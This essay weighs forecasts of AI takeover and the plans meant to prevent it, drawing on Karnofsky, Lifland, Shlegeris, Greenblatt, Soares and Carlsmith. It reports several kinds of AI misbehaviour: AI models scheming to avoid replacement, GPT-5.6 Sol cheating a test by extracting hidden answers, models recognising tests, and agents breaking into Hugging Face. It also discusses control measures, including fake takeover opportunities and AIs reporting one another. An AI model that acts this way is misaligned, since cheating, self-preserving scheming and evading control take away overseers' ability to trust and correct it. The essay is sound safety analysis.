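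The evidence on AI assistants is more encouraging. Teams of Claude agents have reduced several alignment failures in small models, so Siegmann's estimate of a 50% chance of useful assistants looks low. If Magma were certain to have them, her model would give a 77% chance of success. But those agents worked only on failures that researchers could already measure. If Magma had just a 20% chance of getting assistants that can do the harder research, the model would give 44%. Changing this one estimate from 20% to 100% therefore moves the result across nearly her whole range, although she gave no range for the estimate itself.

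### Lifland's paths to success

Lifland is more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that people could trust with full control of the future. Siegmann is unsure whether such an AI is necessary or whether an intent-aligned one, which follows instructions decently, would be enough. This disagreement could account for the whole difference between Siegmann's estimate of 56% and Lifland's of 25%. If an intent-aligned AI had only a 45% chance of leading to the kind Lifland thinks necessary, Siegmann's estimate would fall to about 25%.

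He sees four main paths to an AI of that kind:

- Magma has some conceptual or theoretical insight that nobody foresaw (10%).
- It works out something like agent foundations, a mathematical theory of systems that have goals and make decisions (5%).
- A piecemeal solution turns out to work completely, such as debate or iterated amplification combined with adversarial training and some ability to read the AI's internal states (5%).
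- AIs help Magma become much better at reading those states, and it redirects the AI's search for plans towards human values (5%).

Adding these gives 25%, which is right only if no two paths could both succeed. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only slightly lower, at 1 − 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 23%.

A plan with several ways to succeed is usually better than one with several conditions that must all hold. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's 2025 safety plan on these grounds and lists eight conditions the plan depends on. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working.

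Lifland thinks the most promising of his paths all need a large amount of help from AI, so they would probably all fail together if Magma couldn't trust that help. If he agreed with Siegmann that Magma has a 50% chance of getting useful assistants, his 25% estimate would imply a 50% chance of success with them, which is the bottom of her range. They seem to disagree more about alignment by default, which isn't among his four paths. Without it, Siegmann's model would give 39%.

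### Would piecemeal fixes be enough?

Lifland gives three reasons for being more pessimistic than Karnofsky. He thinks dangerous AIs will probably have an advantage over defenders. He also thinks deception will be hard to deter, partly because people will struggle to judge debates. Finally, he doubts that piecemeal, or "hacky", fixes will work without a better theory. Karnofsky's Magma has no grand theory of how to make an AI trustworthy. It combines partial methods, tests the result and repairs the faults it finds.

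Siegmann and Lifland are confused and sceptical about whether this would work, but they find some encouragement in the Wright brothers, who were the first to control a powered flying machine in sustained flight, though others had built flying machines before them. The brothers studied earlier work, built a wind tunnel to get better data and flew each new glider as a kite before anyone rode on it. They also thought hard about how flights failed. They learned from their experiments that when a glider banked, extra drag on the rising wing could swing the nose away from the turn, a problem now called adverse yaw, and they eventually corrected it with a movable rudder.

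An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants theory to come first, instead uses the analogy of people trying to reach the Moon by rocket before anyone understands gravity and motion. They could build bigger engines by trial and error, but they would still be wrong to aim at where the Moon appears in the sky.

Engineers can sometimes succeed without a full theory. Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of how a real wing produces lift in 1918, 15 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. But experiments with gliders had two advantages that Magma's may lack. First, people could learn from even the worst failures. The Wrights learned from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal, who died after a glider crash in 1896. After an AI takeover, people might have no chance to use what they had learned. Second, a glider flies the same way whether or not anyone is testing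 it, while recent AI models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

The rocket analogy is strongest where Magma has only one attempt, and weaker as an argument that theory must come first. Newton found a compact theory of gravity, but alignment may have no such theory. Developers also built today's capable models without fully understanding why they work. Even with Newton's laws, rocket engineers needed many failed launches to make their rockets reliable.

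Trial and error therefore seems reasonable for any fault that Magma can observe and still correct. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar approach for early AI systems of roughly human ability. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can still catch and fix misalignment. The title compares their safeguards to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

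Lifland mainly doubts that this would be enough for much more powerful AI, which could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. He gives piecemeal methods only a 5% chance of being the complete solution, but thinks they might help Magma find a more principled one. That would fit much of Karnofsky's plan, as long as Magma used its early AIs to look for explanations as well as fixes.

### How Shlegeris thinks the plan could fail

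Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described a similar plan for Magma in a 2023 talk. He later wrote that if labs followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he would expect roughly a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He called this risk totally unacceptable and regretted sounding so relaxed about it in the talk. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances.

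Shlegeris worries about the same two problems as Karnofsky: an AI may learn to manipulate the people who judge it, or it may behave well only until it has real power. In his version of the scenario, Magma also relies on AI help with the judging and on fake opportunities to take over, but he sees no guarantee that either will work. Spotting a fake opportunity is in theory easier than constructing a convincing one, which gives the AI an advantage. But Magma can run the same AI repeatedly and learn which fakes fool it. Shlegeris thinks that might be enough, but he can't prove it.

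He also thinks Magma might survive deploying AIs that want to take over, as long as they fail. Dictators hated by much of the population often stay in power by dividing their armed forces and making potential plotters suspicious of one another. Magma could similarly stop its AIs from relying on one another by training them to report security holes that other copies had put in its code.

Shlegeris's central question was whether the AIs could keep up a deception until they had a chance to take over, or whether Magma would get enough useful work out of them first. He imagined needing a trillion person-years of work, about 170 times what the world's six billion workers do in a year. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot somewhat reassured him because it didn't seem able to stick to a scheme for long.

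That reassurance is weaker now because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for several days. This was still far short of a deception lasting months.

Shlegeris would feel much safer if companies automated research over a decade instead of a single year, and if they had stronger arguments for safety than the rough tests in his plan. He thought it plausible that people should aim to coordinate enough to bring the risk down to about 1%. But he expected companies to do something even riskier than his plan, so he still thought it worth helping them at least match it.

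### Later estimates

More recent estimates also depend heavily on how much people are willing to do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort and political will. Plan A has the most support. In Plan D, a small team inside the company works with limited computing power, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

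The Magma scenario is closest to Plan C, in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of those months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises detailed advice for a company in that position. The company would keep improving its AIs until they were capable enough to take over AI and safety research. It would then pause for most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy, and then let them manage the development of their successors.

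The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" of following this advice. That could mean a chance above 50%, or only that a takeover is more likely than any other single outcome. Either reading seems closer to Lifland's forecast than to Shlegeris's 2023 estimate of a 10–20% risk. Part of the reason may be that the company's lead is shorter than Magma's. The roadmap is a very rough draft, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

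According to the roadmap, the most worrying way to fail is for AIs to plant their own aims in future models while designing those models' training or writing the data for it. Magma could therefore lose control of its next AI even if it kept the current one securely contained. The roadmap ranks sabotage of safety research by AIs second. It ranks escape from the company's computers lower, because most of the computing power an AI would need is inside the company.

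These estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimate the chance of a takeover, while Lifland also asks whether people end up with an AI good enough to secure most of the value of the future. All of the figures are rough, since nobody has a track record of predicting events like these.

Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, which recommends a different route. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay would be at least five times as long as Magma's lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe. He considers a verified deal between the United States and China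 the least bad plan he knows of.

### How much extra effort would help

Siegmann and Lifland also estimated how much difference people working on AI risk make. They cared about the effect of doubling the effort, but found it easier to imagine half the talent disappearing. They measured the effect as

(new risk − old risk) ÷ (100% − old risk)

If the risk rose from 20% to 25%, the chance of success would fall from 80% to 75%, and the result would be 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%. They call this a relative increase in risk, but it is the relative decrease in the chance of success.

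Lifland's answer was 3% (range 0.5–10%), and Siegmann's was 0.4% (range 0.1–2%). If we apply these figures to their forecasts for Magma, losing half the talent would lower the chance of success from 25% to 24.25% for Lifland and from 56% to about 55.8% for Siegmann.

Lifland thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can change. He raised his estimate slightly while working on the response because he came to think that a lot of human effort in the final period could determine how well Magma uses its AIs to align more powerful ones.

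Siegmann thinks people have a fairly low chance of fixing the problem at all. She also suspects that the number working on it is either far too low or far too high for a moderate change to make much difference. Her answer is somewhat at odds with her statement that her forecast for Magma would change if she knew how many people would be working on alignment in the scenario. Perhaps she expects the AI assistants to matter much more than additional people.

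Karnofsky believes that the risk is serious and that taking it more seriously will probably reduce it. Both estimates are consistent with this, since they are above zero. Even a small effect could be very valuable. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.75 percentage points would save 60 million lives on average.

Extra effort could also do more good than the average effort so far. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists four ways to improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI companies that are successful and careful. He thought that people worried about existential risk were giving little attention to standards and security, so more work on them might have been especially useful. He acknowledged, though, that many of his readers assumed careful AI companies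 did more harm than good.

Greenblatt's figures suggest that changing what companies and governments do could matter far more than changing the number of researchers. By Siegmann and Lifland's measure, going from his Plan A to his Plan E would eliminate 73% of the chance of success, more than 20 times Lifland's estimate for losing half the talent. But moving between those plans is a much bigger change than losing half the talent, and people who work on AI risk may help bring it about. Greenblatt would concentrate on improving the prospects for Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

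## Avoiding catastrophe by luck, without a careful lab

Magma and IAIA both have to make a lot of good choices. In the last post of the series, from March 2023, Karnofsky says he thinks people could well survive without those good choices. He gives a better than 10% chance that the world avoids an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, where the communities and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence after March 2023 and nobody in them has a highly surprising insight.

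Even under these conditions, the safety researchers of 2023 carry on working, and AI companies still have commercial reasons to stop their products from misbehaving. The claim is only about takeover, and people might avoid that but suffer some other disaster.

Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who considers a takeover nearly certain, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and his conditions leave most of the future unspecified. One forum commenter accepted this only as a weak starting point, arguing that people who introduce revolutionary technologies rarely foresee the long-term effects, and that a good future would need enormous feats of coordination, which seem unlikely to happen by luck. That is a fair worry about the future as a whole, but it is less relevant to whether AI takes over. The commenter agreed that arguments about alignment and the speed of progress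 matter much more than general ones like these.

Another commenter noted that, living alongside humans, housecats have done well, raccoons and rats have got by, and chickens and pigs have done terribly. Someone else mentioned passenger pigeons, which people hunted to extinction. The comparison can support almost any conclusion, depending on which animal one picks.

### Yudkowsky's "death with dignity"

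Karnofsky was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the number of bits of dignity is

log₂(p/(1 − p))

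so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. What a bit is worth depends on where you start. Doubling the odds takes a 0.01% chance of survival to about 0.02%, a 10% chance to about 18%, and a 50% chance to about 67%. Yudkowsky thinks we are near the bottom of this curve, where even excellent work changes the outcome very little. Karnofsky thinks we could easily be somewhere in the middle, where it changes a lot.

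The odds of avoiding catastrophe by luck affect what people should do. Karnofsky describes a common view that nothing matters except buying time for a miracle and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He thinks many more ordinary things help, including standards, security, and people who communicate well and have a good reputation with regulators. He suspects, though he is uncomfortable saying so, that the first view partly appeals to people who would much rather do theory than public relations. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show who is right about the odds. Karnofsky has kept to his view since, in his June 2023 playbook and in a later remark that AI safety has practical jobs for people with almost any skill.

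Yudkowsky expects to be wrong about many things, but he argues against counting on luck because mistakes about a difficult new technology usually make it harder to get right. When engineers misunderstand a rocket, it normally explodes even sooner than they feared, rather than landing on target with half the fuel left over. He therefore thinks that an AI alignment plan that seems 40% likely to work has essentially no chance in real life.

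Karnofsky says that, in his experience, most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, including organisations he helped to build. People eradicated smallpox, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though he doubts that anyone handled either threat especially well. Flawed protection can still work, as when a bed net with gaping holes keeps someone from getting malaria.

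Both men choose examples that suit their arguments. Smallpox is a poor comparison for AI takeover, because vaccinators who failed in one village could go back and try again. Nuclear weapons are a better one, though a single nuclear accident would probably not have killed everyone. The rocket comparison may also mislead, because one broken part can destroy a rocket, but several imperfect safeguards can sometimes make up for one another's failures. Which comparison fits better depends a lot on what training does to an AI.

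### Four uncertainties about training

Karnofsky thinks that ordinary training is probably dangerous, but that this depends on four things that are hard to predict:

- how accurate the rewards are;
- whether an AI more naturally learns the rule people intended or some other rule, such as getting as much reward as possible;
- how far training rewards outcomes instead of steps that people have approved;
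- whether a sufficiently capable AI tends to form ambitious goals.

In March 2023, Karnofsky thought the first three looked fairly favourable, largely because the leading models had learned mostly by prediction, with very little reinforcement learning. They had therefore had few chances to earn reward by deceiving anyone, and he thought deception might conflict with other habits they had learned. Developers did little training on the outcomes of long tasks because it was unwieldy.

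On the fourth question, he said only that current methods were not clearly set up to produce "maximisers", meaning AIs that pursue some goal as far as possible.

Karnofsky could imagine models like those of 2023 becoming transformative with only a few additions. Developers might make them larger, train them on images or video, let them handle much longer texts, and write software that lets them delegate work to copies of themselves. A person could then teach a model a job by criticising its attempts over hundreds of pages, without any further training. He guessed that developers would rely more on outcomes than this, which would make things worse. He still thought they might end up with AIs of roughly human ability that had no ambitious goals of their own.

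### How training changed after 2023

Developers made all those additions, but they also did far more reinforcement learning, which taught OpenAI's o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Karnofsky had thought a small amount would be enough. A later reviewer of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Karnofsky published the same month, didn't know why, and suggested that reinforcement learning had seemed less important before those two models succeeded. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct final answers in the right format, without grading individual steps of reasoning. Companies train coding agents in a similar way. The agent takes many steps, and its reward depends heavily on whether the finished program passes the tests.

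So the industry moved away from the approach that Karnofsky thought was most likely to avoid catastrophe by luck. More training on outcomes gives models more chances to learn to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that at least one leading model learned to. An automatic test can be more accurate than a tired person until a model finds a way around it. But two of the four uncertainties, the accuracy of rewards and the reliance on outcomes, look worse than they did in 2023.

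The evidence on the other two is mixed. Despite its title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made a similar point in a December 2025 talk. He complained that some people treat every strange episode, such as the behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as evidence of danger but ignore the years in which chatbots have mostly been reasonable assistants.

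He also thinks that if the most worrying theory of AI motives were right, researchers should have seen a particular kind of scheming by now, and they haven't. According to this theory, training gives AIs alien desires, so a capable model might realise that it wants nothing like what people want, conclude that it should take over, and scheme to do so. Researchers have seen AIs scheme to get reward or to avoid replacement, but not for this reason. That is somewhat reassuring, though it would be more so if models didn't so often recognise when researchers are testing them.

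Carlsmith didn't find everything he saw reassuring. He read out part of an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning kept lapsing into near-gibberish about "illusions" and "watchers". He said it wasn't crazy to see this as the work of an alien mind that might betray you.

### Why it might matter which AIs are more numerous

Suppose people get lucky and human-level-ish AI, Karnofsky's term for AI roughly as capable as people and not far beyond them, turns out to be easy to align. Most developers would then align their AIs, if only because customers prefer it. Careless or malicious developers would still produce some dangerous AIs, but these would be a small minority.

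The majority could then do a great deal of safety work. Karnofsky thinks AIs would be particularly useful for studying the internal states of other models, because large numbers of fairly limited AIs could grind through the analyses. He points out that safety work doesn't have to keep pace for ever with research that makes AI more powerful, because one big success might be enough. He can imagine three:

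- AIs discover a cheap way to align much more powerful systems, and nearly everyone adopts it.
- They produce such a convincing demonstration of danger that governments set up a strict system of standards and monitoring.
- They find and fix so many security holes that people can safely contain even extremely capable AIs.

After any of these, people and their AIs could use their advantage to make dangerous AIs even rarer, as Magma would with its safe systems.

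A forum commenter was more optimistic than Karnofsky about the second route. The commenter thought that AI was already a top geopolitical priority for the United States, so the government would consider almost any measure once the danger was obvious. By the end of 2026, AI agents had attacked a real company, and the American government's main response was a voluntary accord. This suggests that a demonstration would have to be extremely convincing, though it isn't a decisive test because the attack fell well short of a catastrophe.

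A large population of AIs could also threaten people. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an earlier post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat people without being cleverer than them, if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. The hopeful story also involves a large population of AIs, but most of them are on our side.

This makes it risky to think of the AIs as a crowd in which most happen to be good. A million copies of one model will tend to share its faults. If five companies each ran a million copies of a single model, the balance between safe and dangerous AIs would depend on only five training runs. Perhaps four of the five models would be safe, but if the companies all used similar methods, all five could easily go wrong together.

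### When capability outruns the supervisors

The first objection is that there may never be a period when aligned AIs of roughly human ability can help people. Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly begin to carry over to all kinds of new problems, but its alignment doesn't carry over nearly as well. Whatever made the AI safe before would then probably stop working. People would have to align something far more capable than themselves on the first attempt, with little help.

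Karnofsky finds this plausible but hasn't seen a reason to put it above 50%. He does expect progress to be explosive by historical standards, and cites work by the researcher Tom Davidson implying that AI might take only months to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. But a lot of work could get done in a few months. If 100,000 AIs each matched one researcher, they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months. Some of that work can't happen in parallel, though, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

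A lot also depends on how AIs speed up AI research. If they mostly make it cheaper to run more AIs, people will have to manage an enormous workforce of roughly human ability. If they mostly make each AI cleverer, people will soon be supervising something they can't understand. Karnofsky thinks the second is more likely, but he isn't at all sure.

Carlsmith hopes that developers can hold an AI at one level of capability, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. The AI would meet new situations, but it would be the same AI they had tested. He explains that a sudden jump in capability would be so dangerous because it would change the AI after they had tested it. He compares this to getting to know somebody well and then giving them a strange drug that makes them more intelligent, just as you put them in charge of something important.

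One commenter suggested that a sudden jump might be better for the world. They argued that people have never really controlled technological progress, and that a single very powerful AI could fix many underlying problems before it was too late, while slow progress would mean more competing groups to coordinate. This could be right if the first powerful AI is aligned, but the objection is that it won't be.

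Progress since 2023 has been very fast but not sudden. In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported that two leading models had completed 20–40% of tasks that take a person less than an hour, but none of its long tasks, which could take a person more than four hours. Two years later, GPT-5.6 Sol could do about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, by METR's usual way of counting. The two sets of tests differed, and METR didn't consider its figure robust, but the improvement was clearly large.

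However, public results show little sign of one company leaping far ahead. The short leads on Epoch AI's index suggest that progress comes in many fairly small steps, as Karnofsky's argument requires, though the steps might get larger once AIs do most of the research.

The evidence on AI research supports Karnofsky in one respect. AIs began to do useful safety research while people could still supervise them, as teams of Claude agents did in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

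But the agents did well where they could measure success quickly. This strength may help capabilities research more than safety research. A developer can easily score an AI on mathematics or programming, but has no comparable score for whether it would behave well with real power. AIs' capabilities could therefore grow faster than people's ability to supervise them, even without a sudden leap, because AIs are better at the kind of research that makes them more capable. This seems a stronger objection than the original one.

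### When useful research requires dangerous aims

The second objection comes from an exchange between Karnofsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Soares thinks an AI that can do really useful alignment research will almost inevitably be dangerous.

They discussed a training method Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed unusually safe. Developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it can do first-rate alignment research. They then use a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Nobody pushes the AI to get results by whatever means work, and Alice is a decent person, so a perfect imitation of her should be safe.

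*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes roughly how Soares expects the imitation to go wrong. At first the AI learns simple facts about Alice, such as that after she examines one neuron in a network she examines another. Eventually it has to predict what she does when she has decoded every neuron and must decide what to try next, and simple patterns no longer help. The AI might write a lot of text that sounds like Alice but makes no progress, which would make it useless for research. Otherwise it has to learn the general habits Alice uses when she is stuck: asking what she is really trying to achieve, looking for ways to keep her options open, and removing whatever is in her way.

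Those habits are useful for almost any goal, including bad ones, and people use them constantly, so the training data is full of examples. An AI can learn much less from the data about why Alice would never do something terrible. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. An AI can therefore predict her good behaviour without learning her values.

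Mistakes in the two kinds of habit also have different consequences. An AI that is bad at removing obstacles will fail and can notice that it has failed, but an AI with slightly wrong values may get no such signal. When it considers what it is really trying to achieve, as good researchers do, it may arrive at an answer that Alice would find appalling.

Soares was about 85% confident of this. Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70% if he thought about it much harder, but he had two main doubts. He thought an AI might learn fairly easily to avoid outrageous acts, a much lower standard than having perfect values. He also thought it could do excellent research while remaining "dumb in many ways", without reflecting much on its own goals. He had discussed similar ideas with several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, and believed, though he said he was very unsure, that they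 had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it.

Even so, the two agreed on what was at stake. If this unusually safe method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think the world could get lucky with more realistic methods too. At 10% or less, he would think people needed a big breakthrough.

A commenter on the discussion gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did. The commenter thinks research is difficult mostly because useful ideas are hard to find among a vast number of possibilities, and that abandoning wrong ones is relatively quick. But the commenter also described how an AI could go wrong while working on corrigibility. If it found that the original version was impossible, it might ask why it had wanted corrigibility and look for another way to get what it wanted. An AI whose goals only roughly matched ours would be especially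 likely to find a loophole where its goals differ from ours.

The later reviewer thought neither side's case was decisive but agreed more with Soares. An imitation good enough to be useful might have to reflect on its goals, since working on alignment had led the reviewer to reflect a lot on their own. A good imitation of a person might not be safe anyway, because many people would abuse unlimited power. A forum commenter on the luck argument cited autocrats as evidence, but added that people who fight their way to absolute power may be worse than average to begin with.

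### Whether alien motives would be fatal

Soares and Yudkowsky later made a related argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange desires, and that a superintelligence with such desires will take over and create a world that people would consider worthless.

Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may well be strange. One argument that they will be compares training to evolution, which favoured creatures that left more descendants but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive. A model trained on human writing, by contrast, does have concepts of goodness and honesty.

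His main objection is that an AI can be strange without causing a catastrophe. It will behave badly in some unfamiliar situations, but these may not be the situations that matter, and the bad behavior may not include seizing power. For example, adding a pattern of static to a picture of a gorilla can make an image classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, but the classifier still does quite well on most new pictures.

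The authors' argument is stronger if people are going to build an AI that rules the universe, because even a small error in its values could then be disastrous. But Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He would build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people make better decisions, including about whether to build anything more powerful. Researchers have long argued that slightly wrong values could be disastrous, but he knows of no comparable argument that a slightly imperfect AI would refuse correction.

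*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further and finds it at least plausible that ordinary training would lead AIs to follow instructions even if they had enough freedom to take over. It also notes that people still want children even though contraception is available.

A forum commenter on the luck argument went further, arguing that good values should be easier to teach than great ability, because a model picks up human values from text, where people discuss them endlessly, whereas acting effectively over a long period is hard to learn. Another commenter replied that a model may know exactly what would make people happy without caring about it. The second commenter's argument seems stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers even though it presumably knew that METR didn't want it to. Models have also learned to do long tasks more easily than the first commenter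 expected.

None of this fully answers Soares, because Carlsmith agrees that an AI that persistently and creatively pursues long-term results will have reasons to resist correction. He thinks researchers can use experiments to get much better at predicting how AIs behave in new situations, but only if the AIs aren't deliberately misleading them.

Karnofsky and Soares tried to find evidence that would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI became the main contributor to alignment research, and that research was about as good as the weaker papers on a list of respected work. The AI would have to be built with methods much like those of early 2023 and still seem silly in important ways. Soares doubted they would get a clear signal, because he considered a lot of admired alignment work hopeless.

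His doubt looks justified. The Claude agents produced working alignment methods and showed no sign of having formed dangerous goals. But they were improving scores on known problems, whereas Karnofsky wanted an AI to push beyond the frontier of research without relying on a trick. The developers had also used far more reinforcement learning than he had in mind. Karnofsky could call the result encouraging and Soares could call it irrelevant without contradicting what either said in 2023.

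### When attack beats defence

The third objection is that a few dangerous AIs might be enough to cause a catastrophe, however many good ones there are. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steve Byrnes (2022) gives several reasons to expect this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust their good AIs enough to let them do what defence requires, and a good AI has to respect limits that a rogue one can ignore. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would be enough. The measures he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

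*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches similar conclusions. It expresses the hope that whoever controls the first aligned AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments accept it. That would require a lot of good judgement from a few people, which Karnofsky tries to avoid relying on in his luck argument.

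Karnofsky respects Byrnes's argument but thinks it assumes that there are fairly simple ways to destroy the world which only drastic measures could stop. History offers little support for this assumption. Capable people who want mass destruction, even if it kills them too, are rare but exist, and none has come close to destroying everyone. Individuals have done the most damage by gaining followers or control of a government, and a society full of good AIs could make both harder for a rogue AI. If a few people survived an attack, they and their many AIs might still defeat the attackers.

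He adds that a misaligned AI is less likely to attack if it will probably lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives good reasons to doubt this. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to none. It might misjudge its chances, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Since companies replace their models every few months, a model with bad aims could have a reason to act at the first opportunity, even a poor one.

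*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is more hopeful about some kinds of defence, and calls cybersecurity "probably defense-dominated". It points out that people can write complex programs with almost no bugs. Donald Knuth, for instance, stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed errors since. Many break-ins succeed because a hospital or city hall can't afford staff to install updates and watch its network, or because somebody falls for a fraudulent message. Capable AIs could do a lot of the tedious security work cheaply.

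*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues more broadly against a scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone by 2030. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by then, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings to stop the spread of disease, and might even learn to adjust people's immune systems to each new pathogen.

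This is a good reply to anyone who imagines that only the attacking side will change rapidly. But the second-strongest AI needs permission and money to work on millions of buildings, and it has to finish before the attack. Software is easier to defend because a fix for one computer can protect every similar computer at almost no cost. But defenders still have to install the fix in time, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The balance between attack and defence will probably vary between fields, and an attacker can choose the field where defence is weakest.

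Two forum commenters discussed a more exotic case, in which a single misaligned AI launches a self-replicating probe into space. One thought the probe would be extremely hard to find and stop. The other replied that objects in space are easy to track and that a missile could catch the probe, because the probe would eventually have to slow down and the missile wouldn't. The AI would also need to build or steal a rocket without anybody noticing.

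### Whether three doubtful objections make failure likely

Karnofsky considers each of the three objections plausible but less than 50% likely, which doesn't mean all three are probably wrong. Soares made a similar point about his own pessimism. He was only 85% confident about the dangers of training an AI researcher, but much more confident of doom because he saw many separate ways to fail. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that success requires clearing a variety of technical, political and moral hurdles.

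Suppose that each objection has a 45% chance of being right and that any one of them would be enough to cause a takeover. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.55³ ≈ 17%

so at least one is right 83% of the time. But the objections probably aren't independent. If intelligence turns out to be more powerful than people expect, AIs may both improve faster and find better ways to attack. To see how much this could matter, imagine that the world is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each objection is more likely to be right in a hard world:

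| How the objections are related | Chance that all three are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| Each 20% likely in an easy world and 70% likely in a hard one | 27% |
| Each 5% likely in an easy world and 85% likely in a hard one | 43% |
| Always right or wrong together | 55% |

Each objection is 45% likely to be right overall in every row, yet the chance that all three are wrong more than triples from the first row to the last. One objection being wrong could also make another more likely to be right. Slower progress, for example, makes the first objection less likely to be right, but it gives more groups time to build dangerous AIs, which could make the third more likely. In that case, the chance that all three are wrong could be below 17%.

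The third objection also matters only if the other two turn out to be wrong. If AIs have dangerous aims from the start, the good ones won't outnumber the bad ones, and it makes little difference whether attack beats defence. We therefore need the chance that attack beats defence if progress is slow enough and alignment is easy enough. Karnofsky doesn't estimate this chance, and it could be quite different from his overall estimate.

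His claim of a better than 10% chance holds up fairly well under this arithmetic. Even in the independent case, reaching 10% would require only a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover if all three objections were wrong. People might also avoid a takeover even if some of the objections were right. If the chance of avoiding one were 80% when all three were wrong and 20% otherwise, the overall chance in the independent case would be about 30%.

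The number of objections also depends partly on how someone divides them. A pessimist could split the third into separate objections about computer attacks, engineered diseases and propaganda, which would make the total look worse even though the world was the same. An optimist could do the same with Karnofsky's three routes to success. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 66%.

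So Karnofsky can defend his claim that luck might be enough, but his estimates are compatible with a takeover being more likely than not, and he didn't suggest otherwise. He wrote that people could be doomed even if their efforts went as well as anyone could reasonably expect, or fine even if they went about as badly as possible.
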